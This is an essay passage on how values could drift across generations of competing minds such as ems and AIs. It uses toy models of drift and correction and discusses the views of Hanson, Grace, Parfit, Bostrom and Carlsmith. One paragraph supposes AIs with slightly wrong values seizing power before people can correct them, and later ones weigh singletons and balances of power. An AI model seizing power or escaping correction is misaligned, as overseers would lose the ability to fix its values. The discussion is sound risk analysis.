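The total can also fall much faster than this, because each generation judges the next by its own values and not by the original ones. Suppose each generation's values point in a direction, like a compass needle, and the value it places on another generation's future is the cosine of the angle between them. Two of the earlier goods that shared a limited budget behave exactly this way. If values turn by 8.1 degrees per generation, each generation rates the next one's future at 99% of its own ideal. But if every turn is in the same direction, values have moved 89 degrees after only 11 generations, and about 1% of the value is left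 by the original standard. If each turn is equally likely to be left or right, the average value left is 90% after 11 generations and falls to 37% only after 100. So a steady push from competition could be far more dangerous than random drift of the same size.

The losses would not compound in this way if successors were exact copies. An em could copy itself a million times without any drift in values. Drift depends on how often minds change through learning, redesign or selection. Selection also requires differences between minds, so choosing a thousand clans from eight billion people might change values a lot at once and then very little, until somebody discovered new ways to adjust a mind.

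The decline may also have a floor. Suppose that 60% of a future's value comes from things that competition rewards, such as knowledge and cooperation, and that only the other 40% shrinks, by 1% per generation. About 75% of the original value is left after 100 generations, and the total never falls below 60%. This assumes that the total is the sum of the two parts. If the parts multiply instead, the total falls toward zero as the unprotected part disappears.

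Some lost values can also return. The Hear This Idea episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* discusses the rise of farming as a possible case of a future nobody chose. Hanson thinks it took strong cultural pressure to turn foragers into farmers, and that people have moved back toward foragers' attitudes as industry made them rich. If he is right, thousands of years of farming suppressed those attitudes without destroying them. Ems who kept human brains might recover a love of leisure in the same way if they ever became rich, but minds that had deleted it could not.

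The philosopher Derek Parfit described a different kind of gradual loss in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986). He imagined a series of worlds, each with more people but slightly worse lives than the one before. Every step can look like an improvement because so many more people exist. In the final world, an enormous number of people have lives barely worth living, in which the only good things are potatoes and muzak, a bland background music. Parfit suggested that a change could be for the worse if it removed one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, even if it brought people a greater sum of benefits.

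Suppose that each step doubles the population and makes each life 10% less valuable. After 50 steps, each life is worth about half a percent of what it was, but the total value has grown almost six-trillion-fold. Someone who adds up wellbeing would call every step an improvement, but someone who thinks no amount of lesser things can replace the best ones would say the future had lost nearly everything that made it special. An em economy could take similar steps, since each additional copy adds a life and slightly lowers wages. Hanson would deny that the lives end up barely worth living, because he expects productive people to be happy. But workers could stay cheerful and still lose great art, deep friendships and long idle afternoons, one at a time, as each became too expensive.

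### Keeping correction ahead of drift

In Frank Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, a paraphrased account of several conversations with Hanson, Grace says it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produce nothing she considers good. Hanson replies that values have changed greatly throughout history and we should expect this to continue. He later made a similar argument in objecting to Yudkowsky and Soares. In *Earth A Status Report*, on Overcoming Bias, he accepts that evolution will keep changing his descendants, including their values where necessary.

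In her essay on fragility, Grace had described what could stop this. If AIs with slightly wrong values don't seize power suddenly, and people can still modify them and build new ones, people may be able to correct the values before AIs make most of the decisions. Whether they succeed depends on how strongly the wrong values push the world off course, how fast their influence grows, and how quickly and deeply people can correct them.

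Drift and correction can reach a stable balance. Suppose each generation loses 1% of the value it inherits, and people who still hold the original values then restore some fraction of everything missing. If they restore 5% each time, the value settles at about 84% of the original. If they restore 1%, it settles at about half, and if they restore only 0.1%, at about 9%. So correction doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to continue, and the people who do it need enough power. In the earlier example of two groups whose wealth grew at 2% and 3%, the slower group could have corrected a great deal at the start but almost nothing after 500 years.

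Copyable minds would have some unusual advantages in this race. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save a copy of themselves every five minutes of experience, so a civilization could wake someone from its distant past and ask what they thought of the present. Bostrom suggested safety pacts, in which a person gives trusted agents the power to reverse a change to their mind if the earlier self would not have approved. The overseer could be a copy of the person made just before the change. A society that used copies this way would have something like the fixed standard that researchers use to test chatbots. But the copies would need the power to act on their judgments, and a rival that skipped the pacts could change faster.

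Bostrom doubted that separate groups could control their own evolution. A country might tax minds that rent out their functions and use the money to support those that enjoy life, but less scrupulous countries would outgrow it. Rich individuals who valued play might not preserve it either. More productive minds might rob them, or their own preferences might change. Each might also leave the expense to the others, since one person's contribution would make almost no difference. He concluded that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, could control evolution for long. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or a shared moral code that enforced itself.

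Carlsmith agrees that the best futures would probably require some limits on competition, at least against locusts, but he fears what enforcing them could involve. Somebody would have to stop certain kinds of minds from being created or growing powerful, which reminds him of Cronus, who ate his children to keep them from overthrowing him. The same powers could lead to tyranny or permanent stagnation. A singleton with slightly wrong values would also have no rivals to correct it, so using one to prevent competitive drift brings back the original danger of a single powerful optimizer.

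Dividing power avoids that danger, but Carlsmith doubts that it helps someone whose values none of the powerful agents share. The hope that at least one of many agents will share your values doesn't apply to this case. Rivals might also keep each other from taking their goals to extremes, but he had trouble finding a convincing example. In an em economy, the agents who shared power would all have survived the same competition. A thousand clans might disagree about religion and politics, but if none of them cared about play, a balance of power between them would not bring it back.

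Cotton-Barratt suggests that agents who must deal with one another will reward considerate behavior. This offers more hope, though mainly for some components of value. Clans that had to trade with one another for centuries would have good reasons to stay honest and fair, and perhaps to remain fond of one another. They would have no such reason to care whether their trading partners were conscious, or whether anyone still listened to Mozart.
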